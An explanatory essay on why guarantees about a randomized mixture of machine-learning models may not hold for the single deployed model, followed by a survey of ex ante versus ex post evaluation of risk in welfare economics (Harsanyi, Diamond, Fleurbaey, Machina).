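# When a guarantee about a lottery over models is not a guarantee about the deployed model

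## Lotteries over models and when the draw is made

Many mathematical guarantees in machine learning concern a model picked at random. A theorem may bound the average error of a classifier picked at random from a list, or the average number of safety violations across all versions of a robot controller from one training run. Developers usually deploy one model, and that model can lack a property that the average has. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for its work on safety constraints. A robot in the field runs a single policy (a rule for choosing actions), so the constraints should hold for that policy and not only for an average of the policies from training.

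A developer has two models that carry out tasks for users. Model A completes 90% of its tasks and acts unsafely on 20%. Model B never acts unsafely but completes only 40%. The developer's rules allow unsafe actions on at most 10% of tasks and require at least 60% to be completed, so A breaks the safety rule and B breaks the completion rule. If a fair coin decides which model runs, the average unsafe rate is 10% and the average completion rate is 65%, so the lottery satisfies both rules although neither model does. More generally, if A runs with probability *p*, the average unsafe rate is 0.2*p* and the average completion rate is 0.4 + 0.5*p*, so any *p* from 0.4 to 0.5 satisfies both rules.

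The coin is a lottery over models, meaning a probability distribution from which a person or a program draws the model to use. Many authors call such a lottery a mixture. The draw is the event that determines which model runs, and the deployed model is the one people use afterwards. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), a paper on planning when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, gives the standard definition. A mixture follows each policy on a list with a fixed probability, and its value is the average of the policies' values, weighted by those probabilities. The 10% and the 65% are both weighted averages of this kind.

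Derandomization means replacing the lottery with one fixed model, and sometimes this doesn't weaken the guarantee. The learning algorithms in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) produce classifiers that use randomness each time they predict, and a lemma there shows that a fixed classifier can meet the same error bound when the data follow certain well-behaved distributions, such as a Gaussian. That lemma only has to preserve a low error rate, whereas a fixed model that replaces the coin has to pass two rules that favor different models. A third model might pass both, but we can't conclude from the coin that one exists.

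### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee in expectation bounds a quantity averaged over the lottery. The coin has one for each rule.

A high-probability guarantee is a bound that the drawn model satisfies except with a stated small probability. The coin flip does badly by this standard, because the drawn model meets the safety rule with probability one half, the completion rule with probability one half, and never both.

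A guarantee for every member is a bound that each model in the lottery satisfies. For the coin flip, the bounds that hold for every member are much weaker, at most 20% unsafe and at least 40% completed. A user could rely on these figures without knowing how the coin landed.

A bound that holds for every possible outcome also holds at any required probability, and a high-probability bound implies a bound on the average. For example, if a score between 0 and 1 is at least 0.9 with probability 95%, its mean is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Chen and Long (2026) work out these implications in *Randomized Online Fair Division* for algorithms that randomly allocate goods as the goods arrive.

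It is hard to turn a guarantee about the average into one about the drawn model. The general tool is Markov's inequality, which caps the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level at the quantity's mean divided by that level. If the average unsafe rate is 10%, the drawn model has a rate of 20% or more with probability at most one half, and a coin flip between a 0% model and a 20% model reaches that limit exactly. Lowering the probability of failure to 5% raises the bound on the unsafe rate to 200%, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. Chen and Long give a more extreme example, in which one person picked at random receives everything. Everyone has the same expected share, but every possible outcome is as unequal as it can be.

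A guarantee that holds for every model in the lottery may be unattainable. In Chen and Long's setting, no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of a fair share in every outcome. Their algorithm does guarantee, with a probability that approaches one as the number of people grows, that each person gets at least about 38% of her proportional share, if she may count one good that went to somebody else.

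Some guarantees that practitioners use have the same gap. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that put an interval around a model's prediction, meant to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, Liang and Barber (2023) point out that the usual guarantee averages over the draw of the training data as well as over the case to predict. A 90% guarantee can therefore hold even when there is a 10% chance of drawing training data that produces intervals that almost always miss, provided the intervals almost never miss otherwise. Bian and Barber had already built an algorithm and a data distribution that come close to this worst case for two of the standard methods.

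A third method, split conformal prediction, avoids this problem by holding back some labelled data for calibration. With *n* held-back points and a target miss rate α, the actual miss rate exceeds α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) with probability at most δ. For 1,000 points, a 10% target and δ of 5%, the miss rate is at most about 13.9% for at least 95% of calibration sets, a modest increase over the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two similar guarantees for software that watches a language model's output and raises an alarm past some threshold. The developer can control the monitor's expected loss either on average over calibration sets or for all but a small fraction of them. The second guarantee needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data, and the paper recommends it where a single safety violation would have serious consequences.

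### Once, once per person, or on every query

The average says nothing about when the draw happens. A developer could toss the coin once before deployment and ship the winner to everyone. The software could toss it once for each person who signs up, or again for every query. For any one task, seen in advance, all of these give a 10% chance of an unsafe action. Over many tasks they differ a great deal. Suppose 100 people bring ten tasks each:

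| When the draw happens | Unsafe actions in 1,000 tasks | Chance that a given person meets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before deployment | About 200, or none | 89% for everyone, or 0% for everyone |
| Once per person | About 100 | 89% for about half the people, 0% for the rest |
| On every query | About 100 | 65% for everyone |

Variance explains the first column of figures. Under the coin, whether a single task ends in an unsafe action has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, of which 0.08 is chance within whichever model runs and 0.01 is the difference between the models. If the tasks are independent and the software redraws for each, the variances add up to 90 over 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation of about 9.5 unsafe actions. With one draw for everyone, the part within models still adds up to 80, but the difference between models repeats on every task, so its contribution grows with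 the square of the number of tasks, to 10,000. The standard deviation is then about 100. Adding tasks therefore makes the overall unsafe rate less variable under repeated draws, but has almost no effect on its variability under a single draw.

Drawing per person keeps the total near 100 but puts all of the danger on about half the people. Drawing per query spreads the danger, so more people encounter at least one unsafe action. The choice between them is partly ethical and depends on whether one judges people's prospects before the draw or the outcomes after it.

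When the model is redrawn on every query, a user who wants an unsafe action can also resubmit the task until the coin picks model A. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, describe a similar problem with a spam filter that rejects each spam message with probability 99%, independently each time. A spammer who sends 300 copies of a message has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. As a remedy, they study replacing the coin with a hash function, which turns each input into a fixed but random-looking number, so that the same input always gets the same treatment. A spammer may still get through by changing a few spaces in the message.

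Averaging can also hurt when a model must reach a minimum success rate on each task. Suppose one model solves a certain problem on 15% of attempts and another never does. A mixture that redraws between them with equal odds for each response solves it 7.5% of the time, and so misses a 10% threshold that the first model meets. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, prove that an equal mixture of *M* models meets a given threshold on at least as many problems as its best member does when the threshold is *M* times as high. In general, *M* can't be replaced by a smaller factor.

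In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the draw usually happens once per episode, which is one complete run at a task. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) describes sampling a policy at the start of the episode and keeping it to the end. Keeping the same policy matters because a system that switched partway through a task could behave in ways that no member of the lottery does, and the weighted average would no longer describe it.

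An unintended lottery at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how much the timing of the draw can matter to users. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that about 30% of the users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. The lottery was therefore somewhere between a draw per query and a draw per person, and some users were affected much more than the overall share of requests would suggest.

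### Where the randomness comes from

The coin is a deliberate lottery, since somebody chose the probabilities and could publish them, change them or toss again. Such lotteries often result from training under constraints. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) list group fairness, individual fairness and robustness to attack among the goals whose solutions are often random classifiers. In other cases, people want the randomness for its own sake. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) takes a proposal to retrain a classifier several times and randomize among the results, and extends it to the fair allocation of scarce goods.

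Retraining gives different models because training is partly random. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the effects of the random seed that sets a model's starting state, the order of the training documents, and the choice of checkpoint (the model's state at one step of training). One can measure the effect of the seed by training several models with the same configuration and comparing their scores. This is too expensive for large language models, so the paper proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run as a proxy. A developer who trains a large model once has therefore drawn from a lottery without setting its odds or seeing the other possible models.

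Language models add randomness when they are used, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely word, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The number of requests that a server handles together changes the order of its arithmetic, which changes the rounding and sometimes the answer. All this variation occurs within a single model rather than through a draw between models, so Model A's 20% already includes it.

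That 20%, however, could mean either that A acts unsafely every time on the same fifth of tasks, or that it does so one time in five on any task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into a part from differences between questions and a part from different answers to the same question. Wang counts training seeds as a possible source of the second part. For someone judging a deployed model, it is better to separate the effect of the training seed from the randomness in sampling its answers, because asking the model the same question repeatedly averages out only the sampling randomness.

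The remaining randomness comes from the data and the environment: which examples landed in the training or calibration set, which tasks users bring, and how the world responds to an action. A typical published guarantee averages over this randomness, and also over the training seed when the learning algorithm is itself random. A much-used 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which *PRBench* (2025) restates, bounds the expected gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, where the expectation is over both the training set and the algorithm's random choices. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a high-probability bound for adjusting language models after their main training, and that probability is also over the seed and the sampling of the data. A 1% failure chance in such a bound refers to 1% of possible training runs and datasets, not 1% of users or answers.

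Guarantees for training under constraints often average over a deliberate lottery too, and a single theorem can mix two strengths of guarantee. The algorithm in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) produces a series of policies and picks one uniformly at random when it acts. Its bound holds with high probability over the data, but only for the average over the whole series. "With probability 95%" is then the chance that this average is good, which a reader might mistake for the chance that the policy in use is good. As with the coin between A and B, the average can be good even when the policy in use is not.

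## The ex ante and ex post evaluation of risk

Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about how to judge a lottery when everyone knows that some people will lose but nobody knows who. Ex ante evaluation is based on each person's prospects before the risk resolves. Ex post evaluation means judging each possible final outcome first and then weighting those judgments by probability. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, warn that the Latin can mislead, because both methods apply at the moment of choice, while the outcome is still unknown.

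They give the example of Janet and John, who start out equally well off. One policy raises the well-being of one of them by 900 units, and a fair coin decides which. The other raises both by 400 units for certain. The risky policy produces more total well-being, 900 units against 800. Judged ex ante, it is also equal, since each person expects to gain 450 units, so it is the better policy. Judged ex post, it always leaves one person 900 units ahead of the other, and somebody who cares enough about equality will give up 100 units of total well-being to avoid that.

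### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had proved a theorem that seems to leave no room for such a concern with equality. The lotteries in it assign probabilities to social outcomes, such as who receives what. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from these premises:

1. **Expected utility for individuals.** Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Person *i* then has a utility function *U*ᵢ and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, meaning the average of *U*ᵢ over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
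2. **Expected utility for society.** A "social observer", whoever judges on society's behalf, satisfies the same axioms, with a utility function *W*.
3. **The Pareto principle.** If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

The third premise is the ex ante Pareto principle, because it defers to the preferences people have before the risk resolves. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the conclusion as follows. For every lottery *p*,

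*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*,

where *b* is a constant and all the weights *a*ᵢ are positive.

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two lotteries are equally good if they give everyone the same expected utilities. *W* can therefore depend only on the list of expected utilities. If a fair coin chooses between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries. *W* is also halfway between its two values, because it is an expected utility too. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

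In a weighted sum, an extra unit of utility for Ann counts the same whether she is badly off or well off. Anyone who wants to give more weight to the badly off must therefore reject one of the premises or deny that these utilities measure well-being.

The economist Amartya Sen took the second route. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain. Then *U*(1000) − *U*(500) is larger than *U*(500) − *U*(0). This doesn't necessarily mean that the second $500 would do her more good than the first, because the utilities come entirely from her choices among gambles and may reflect only her taste for risk. Mongin and Pivato accept this point but think that critics often overstate it. They reply that the utilities may still measure well-being, and that further axioms can give them that meaning. Most of the later debate assumes that utilities measure well-being and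 are comparable between people.

### Ann for certain, or a coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In his example, one indivisible good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the person who misses out has 0. Either Ann gets the good for certain, or a fair coin decides between Ann and Bob. (The names come from later authors.) The expected utilities add up to 1 in both cases, so with equal weights Harsanyi's formula makes the two options equally good. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

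Diamond accepts expected utility for individuals but rejects it for society. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets the good, an impartial observer considers the two outcomes equally good. Their average is no better than either, so an impartial observer who maximizes expected utility cannot prefer the toss to simply giving the good to Ann.

The conflict remains even under a weaker theory of rational choice. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace it to a much weaker principle, State Dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. By that principle, the coin and the gift to Ann are equally good. Diamond's supporters therefore have to either count Bob's chance as part of the outcome or accept that an option can be better even though none of its possible outcomes is better.

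Harsanyi answered in the 1970s that a social observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anybody else. Sen replied that this begs the question, since Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Harsanyi's more interesting answer was that a "great lottery of life" had already settled who would be Ann and who would be Bob before the coin toss. Bob had already had an even chance of being Ann, so a second lottery adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato point to later work by Grant and colleagues, who deny that lotteries over a person's identity must obey the same axioms as lotteries over what happens to that person. Harsanyi's answer also seems to justify too much, since it implies that a prize reserved for the eldest son is as fair as a raffle because anyone might have been born first.

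In *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey defends Harsanyi's second premise with a story about a selection device that already contains the winner's name. If the name is legible, using the device is the same as giving the good to the person named, and impartiality makes it equally good whether that is Ann or Bob. Smudging the name should then make no difference, and a coin is such a device, because the way somebody tosses it already determines the winner. Fleurbaey agrees that tossing a coin is better than giving Ann the good if she was chosen because she is "the niece of the king's butler", so he stipulates that an earlier coin toss picked her. The step from the legible name to the smudged one relies on State Dominance again, so the story will mostly persuade people who already accept that principle.

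Bradley and Stefánsson try to explain the value of the coin toss by Ann's and Bob's own utilities. Half a chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, in which case even a plain sum of their utilities favors the lottery. But patients may dislike risk for its own sake. If each values a chance *p* of a kidney at *p*² times the value of the kidney, a half chance is worth a quarter of a kidney to each, and the lottery is worth half as much in total as giving the kidney to one of them.

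### Three criteria

Those who want to count inequality usually apply a function φ to utilities. The function is increasing and concave, so each further unit of utility adds something, but less for people who are already well off. With *u*ᵢ for the utility of person *i*, *n* for the number of people and E for the average over the possible outcomes, three criteria are:

- the ex ante sum, Σ φ(E[*u*ᵢ]), which applies φ to each person's expected utility;
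- the ex post sum, E[Σ φ(*u*ᵢ)], which applies φ to the utilities people end up with and then averages over outcomes;
- Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent, E[φ⁻¹((1/*n*) Σ φ(*u*ᵢ))].

The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. If φ is the square root, and one person has utility 1 and the other has 0, the average of the square roots is 0.5. Squaring that gives an equally distributed equivalent of 0.25. It is therefore just as good for both people to have 0.25 as for one to have 1 and the other 0, even though the total utility is half as large.

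In the table, "opposite fates" means a coin decides which of the two people wins, and "common fate" means the coin decides whether both win or both lose. The last row has no risk and no inequality. The columns use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| | Ex ante sum | Ex post sum | Fleurbaey's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Opposite fates | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 |
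| Common fate | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 each for certain | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

Under opposite fates, each person's expected outcome is 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the ex ante sum is 1.41. The ex post sum is 1, because one person has 1 and the other has 0 whichever way the coin lands. The equally distributed equivalent, which Fleurbaey's criterion uses, is 0.25 for either result. Under common fate, it is 1 if both win and 0 if both lose, with an average of 0.5.

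Only the ex ante sum agrees with Diamond that the coin is better than giving the good to Ann. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that if the observer accepts ex ante Pareto and the two people have the same attitude to risk, the coin is better exactly when society is more averse to inequality than the people are to risk. Here Ann and Bob would each accept 0.5 for certain in place of their half chance, while society would accept 0.25 each in place of one winner and one loser. Since 0.25 is less than 0.5, society is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk, so the coin is better.

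Only Fleurbaey's criterion ranks common fate above opposite fates, although anyone who dreads a catastrophe might rank them the other way. In the 2006 paper, Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that Ann for certain is worst, opposite fates better and common fate best, but none of the three criteria gives that order.

Other formulas give the three cases different scores. Mongin and Pivato discuss one by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, which takes several sets of weights on people and states of the world, computes the weighted average utility under each set, and keeps the lowest. With a suitable choice of weights, Ann for certain scores 0.3, opposite fates 0.4 and common fate 0.5, but it is hard to say why those weights are the right ones. Fleurbaey thinks such compromises combine the drawbacks of the ex ante and ex post approaches. More recently, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting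 for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, have tried to include fair chances in an ex post evaluation.

### Fleurbaey's case for judging outcomes

The main argument for the third criterion is in Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations*, a 2009 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2010. Fleurbaey objects that a change can be acceptable under the ex ante sum even though it is certain to make things worse. Suppose climate change will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the opposite, and that both results are much worse than no change. If nobody's expected utility falls, the change is harmless according to the ex ante sum.

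Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem with two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. In the second, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first lottery and 44.5 from the second, so the ex ante sum is higher for the first. But after the toss, the square roots of the two amounts always add up to 12 in the first lottery and 13 in the second. An observer who uses the ex ante sum therefore chooses the first lottery while knowing that she will prefer the result of the second.

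The last two rows of the table show a different fault in the ex post sum. Under common fate there is never any inequality, and each person is indifferent between the gamble and 0.5 for certain. Yet the ex post sum is 1 for the gamble and 1.41 for the certain option. The square root was meant to penalize inequality, but it also penalizes risk, which Ann and Bob don't mind.

Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, discusses a sharper case by Toby Ord. A lottery gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, at even odds. The alternative gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. The lottery always leaves them equal and gives each an expected utility of 52. Yet the ex post sum is 12 for the lottery and 13 for the alternative, which ranks the alternative higher even though it is more unequal and worse for everyone in expectation. Fleurbaey's criterion gives the lottery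 52 and the alternative 42.25.

Fleurbaey shows that a criterion must take this third form, apart from possible ties, if it satisfies three conditions. The first is a form of State Dominance. The second is that the observer follows everyone's expected utility when all people share the same fate in every outcome, since the population is then like a single person taking a risk. The third is that, where there is no risk, what is better for everyone is better overall.

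The example of opposite fates with the square-root formula shows how the proof works. One winner and one loser is as good as 0.25 each, so dominance lets us replace the outcome after heads, and likewise after tails, with 0.25 each. Everybody then shares the same fate, so the second condition applies and the value is the expected utility, 0.25. The same replacement works for any lottery. The conditions don't require anyone to care about inequality, because ordinary utilitarianism, which uses the plain average instead of the square-root formula, also satisfies them all.

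Anyone who cares about inequality has to give up ex ante Pareto as a general rule. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post criterion with some concern for equality conflicts with it in some cases. According to Alexandrie, many philosophers count this as a strong argument against such criteria, while others accept the conflict. They disagree about whether to defer to unanimous preferences when everyone knows that some of the people who hold them will turn out to be wrong.

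### The argument from full information

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force decided against recommending routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that for each woman the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the few with undiagnosed cancer. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) uses this case to introduce an argument against ex ante Pareto, then develops the argument with a simpler example.

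Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8 each). The second lets one child keep perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child has an even chance of either outcome. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, which is higher than 0.8, so it is better under ex ante Pareto.

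Teresa cares about the worse off. If she knew which child would lose, she would choose 0.8 each over 1 and 0.65. (This takes a stronger aversion to inequality than the square root expresses. With the square root, 1 and 0.65 is as good as 0.816 each. With φ(*u*) = −1/*u* it is only as good as 0.788 each, which would give Teresa's preference.)

She doesn't know which child will lose. But whether she learned that it was Adam or Bill, she would choose the first medicine for that child's sake. So she knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that it would be irrational to choose anything else.

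Suppose that each child has a guardian who thinks only of that child. Both guardians would ask for the second medicine, but only because neither knows how it will turn out, so their agreement is a weak reason for Teresa to choose it. If they did know, one would ask for the first medicine and the other for the second, and Teresa would have to weigh a large loss to one child against a gain to the other. If she could learn the result without giving anything up, she should. If she didn't, she couldn't defend the second medicine to the child who lost by saying that his guardian hadn't known the result either. In this example, she doesn't even need to learn the result.

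The argument wouldn't apply if Adam were the only patient. Teresa would then want the second medicine in one state of the world and the first in the other, so she couldn't work out in advance what she would choose with full information. The same is true if both children are sure to share the same fate. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't object to expected utility in these cases. The argument also wouldn't persuade a utilitarian, who prefers a total of 1.65 to a total of 1.6 with or without the missing information.

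### Replies

One reply is that a fair chance has moral weight of its own. If so, the second medicine leaves one child with a severe impairment after an even chance of perfect sight, which may be less unfair than the same impairment without that chance. The philosopher John Broome has defended including such chances in the description of an outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that, on this view, Teresa may rationally choose the second medicine. She should still choose as she would with full information, but that information now includes the chances people had, and it no longer determines which medicine she should choose. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that unanimous expectations are decisive than against Diamond's claim that fair chances matter.

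Another reply is that if Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted to gamble, perhaps Teresa should respect their autonomy and let them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that deferring to preferences based on incomplete information promotes autonomy. They add that Teresa owns the medicine, so she doesn't take away any choice that Adam and Bill have a right to make. This second answer wouldn't apply if Adam and Bill owned the medicine.

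Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that an agent should often follow the expected interests of the people she acts for. A doctor shouldn't advise a patient to have a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. The Task Force partly resembles such an agent, but its members are also public officials responsible for the distribution of health. Suppose they could make screening worthwhile for each woman by moving money into better equipment, but this caused small losses in other services. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that preventing early deaths might justify the move, even if each woman's overall prospects fell slightly.

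Another argument is that ex ante Pareto needs a clearer definition before anyone accepts or rejects it, because a person's prospects can depend on how one picks her out. Under the second medicine, "Adam" has an expected utility of 0.825, but "the child who will do worse", who is either Adam or Bill, has a utility of 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to complete the definition. It rejects one as a disguised form of utilitarianism and favors a stricter reading, on which the principle favors a policy only if it is better for everyone under every way of picking people out. The second medicine fails that test, so on this reading Teresa can choose the first without violating the principle.

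Fleurbaey himself raises the most serious objection to his criterion, which is that it can count a person's presence against a gamble that doesn't affect them. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2, and Ann can exchange hers for an even chance of 4 or 0. The gamble leaves her expected utility at 2 and doesn't affect Bob. If Ann were alone, the criterion would be indifferent. With Bob present and the square root for φ, it assigns 2.91 if she wins and 0.5 if she loses. The average is 1.71, so the criterion ranks the gamble below the 2 it assigns to not gambling.

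The dead are the clearest case of people who face no risk. If the criterion covers everyone who has ever lived, the well-being of past generations can change which risks present and future generations ought to take. If it excludes the dead, the evaluation depends on when one makes it.

Fleurbaey shows that one possible repair, combined with dominance, rules out any aversion to inequality. The repair is a rule that, when a group shares a common risk and nobody else is affected, the group's expected utility decides. Suppose again that Ann and the other person start with 2 each. If Ann exchanges her 2 for an even chance of 4.01 or 0.01, her expected utility rises to 2.01, so the rule ranks her gamble above 2 each. If instead both people face a shared, even chance of 2.99 or 0.99, each expects only 1.99, so the rule ranks the shared gamble below 2 each. Ann's gamble is therefore better than the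 shared one. If the coin lands well, Ann's gamble gives 4.01 to her and 2 to the other person, while the shared gamble gives 2.99 each. If it lands badly, Ann's gamble gives 0.01 and 2, while the shared gamble gives 0.99 each. With the square root, the equal outcome is better in both cases, so dominance ranks the shared gamble at least as high as Ann's, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

Fleurbaey argues that it isn't absurd to worry that a gamble might leave future people worse off than their ancestors, and that many ideas about sustainability express the same worry. He adds that few decisions in practice would depend on whether one counts the dead. These points make the drawback easier to accept, but anyone averse to inequality still has to reject either dominance or the rule about unaffected people, and both principles look reasonable.

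### When people's beliefs differ

In all these examples, everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show how important this agreement is. When probabilities are known and shared, a planner who is indifferent to inequality can both respect people's prospects and maximize expected social welfare. Harsanyi's weighted sum does both, because the sum of expected utilities equals the expected sum of utilities. The conflict in the table arises only when φ is concave.

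When people hold different beliefs, even the plain sum can't satisfy both demands. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two people, A and B, and two possible states. A thinks the first state has a probability of 60%, and B thinks the second does. A prospect gives A 20 units in the first state and −10 in the second, and gives B the reverse. Each expects to gain 8 units, so both prefer the prospect to getting nothing, but they agree only because each expects to win at the other's expense.

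In that example, total utility still rises by 10 units in either state. If the loss is 25 instead of 10, each person still expects to gain 2 units, but total utility falls by 5 in either state. Ex ante Pareto therefore implies accepting a prospect that is certain to reduce total utility.

The general result is an impossibility theorem. Suppose that A, B and the observer all maximize expected utility using their own probabilities, that the observer respects ex ante Pareto, and that A and B agree about at least one pair of prospects. Then A and B must have identical beliefs if their utility functions differ. The example shows why. To follow both people's preferences, the observer would have to give the first state a weight of 60% when she counts A's utility and 40% when she counts B's, but as an expected utility maximizer she can assign only one probability to each state.

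Mongin (2016) calls agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity" and argues that people's unanimous preferences carry no moral weight unless they also share their reasons. This supports ex post evaluation, since an observer can defer to people about what they value without deferring to them about the facts.

One proposed repair, by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, applies the Pareto principle only to prospects that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Mongin and Pivato show that this can fail as well. Suppose there are three states, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A learns that the third state is not the true one, and B learns the same about the first. Each now gives the second state a probability of about 4%. One prospect pays both of them 100 in the first and third states, and another pays both 100 in the second. A and B agree that the first prospect has about a 96%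 chance of paying, so under the restricted principle it is the better prospect. But their combined information implies that the second state is the true one, in which the first prospect pays nothing.

Ex post evaluation requires a list of final outcomes, but an outcome in one description is a gamble in a more detailed one. Mongin and Pivato credit this difficulty to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse. For example, "Bill has a severe impairment" leaves open what work he will find and whether a later treatment will help him. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an ex post observer changes her mind each time she describes the outcomes in more detail, while the answer under the ex ante principle stays the same.

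## Whether a lottery still matters after the draw

When Diamond's coin lands in Ann's favor, she has the good and Bob has nothing, just as if someone had handed it to her. Bob had a half chance before the toss, but he no longer has it. If a developer draws a model once and runs it for years, the model makes all of its decisions after the draw. It therefore matters whether a fair draw makes its result fair now.

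### Tossing again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, raised the problem with a story about a mother with two children and one treat she can't divide. As Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues retell it in *When Fair Isn’t Fair* (2020), she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abby wins the toss. Ben points out that his mother is again choosing between a sure gift to one child and a toss, and that she has just shown she prefers the toss. His mother replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance." If Ben's argument is good, the loser of the second toss can use it too, and nobody ever gets the treat.

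The difficulty arises for anyone who thinks a toss is strictly better than either of its results. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson trace it to two assumptions. The first, which they call consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The second, reduction, is that a plan is exactly as good as a one-off option with the same result in every state of the world. Reduction implies that the mother should plan to toss once and act on the result, since she prefers that option, but consequentialism implies that she should ignore the toss once it is over, and so toss again.

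Machina answers by giving up consequentialism. The mother counts the risk Ben has already borne, and a child who had a 50% chance and lost is not in the same position as a child who never had one. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the argument that the charge of inconsistency assumes one can judge the rest of a plan separately from what might have happened, which people like the mother deny.

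But the toss no longer affects anyone. Both children want the treat as much as before, and Ben's lost chance does nothing for him now. Bradley and Stefánsson strengthen this objection with a case in which keeping to the plan does slightly less good. A planner can give a good to Robbie or toss a coin for it between two other people, but the toss slightly reduces what the good is worth to the winner. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more widely. After the toss, the chances have already been spread, and Robbie would get slightly more out of the good than the winner would. If only the future counts, she should then give the good to Robbie, and a planner who foresaw this would not toss the coin at all.

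Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance can benefit people in itself, whether they win or lose, and that the planner destroys this benefit if she ignores the result. They also explain why a second toss would be wrong. If the mother tosses again whenever Abby wins, Ben gets the treat if he wins the first toss (one half) or loses it and wins the second (one quarter), so his chance was three quarters all along and Abby's was one quarter. The mother could fairly have decided beforehand to toss twice and count only the second toss, but it is unfair to toss again because of who won. Another explanation, which they consider compatible with theirs, is that Abby owns the treat once she has won it. That explanation doesn't require chances to have value in themselves.

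Past chances can also enter a formula for judging outcomes. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, give an example in which a person's situation after the draw counts as λ times the utility she got plus 1 − λ times the utility she could expect beforehand. Take λ = ½ and add up the square roots for the two children:

- If Abby gets the treat without a toss, the children's situations are 1 and 0, and the sum is 1.
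- If she wins a single fair toss, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum is 1.37.
- If the mother tosses again after Abby's win, the original chances become one quarter and three quarters, and the sum averages 1.35 over the two results of the second toss.

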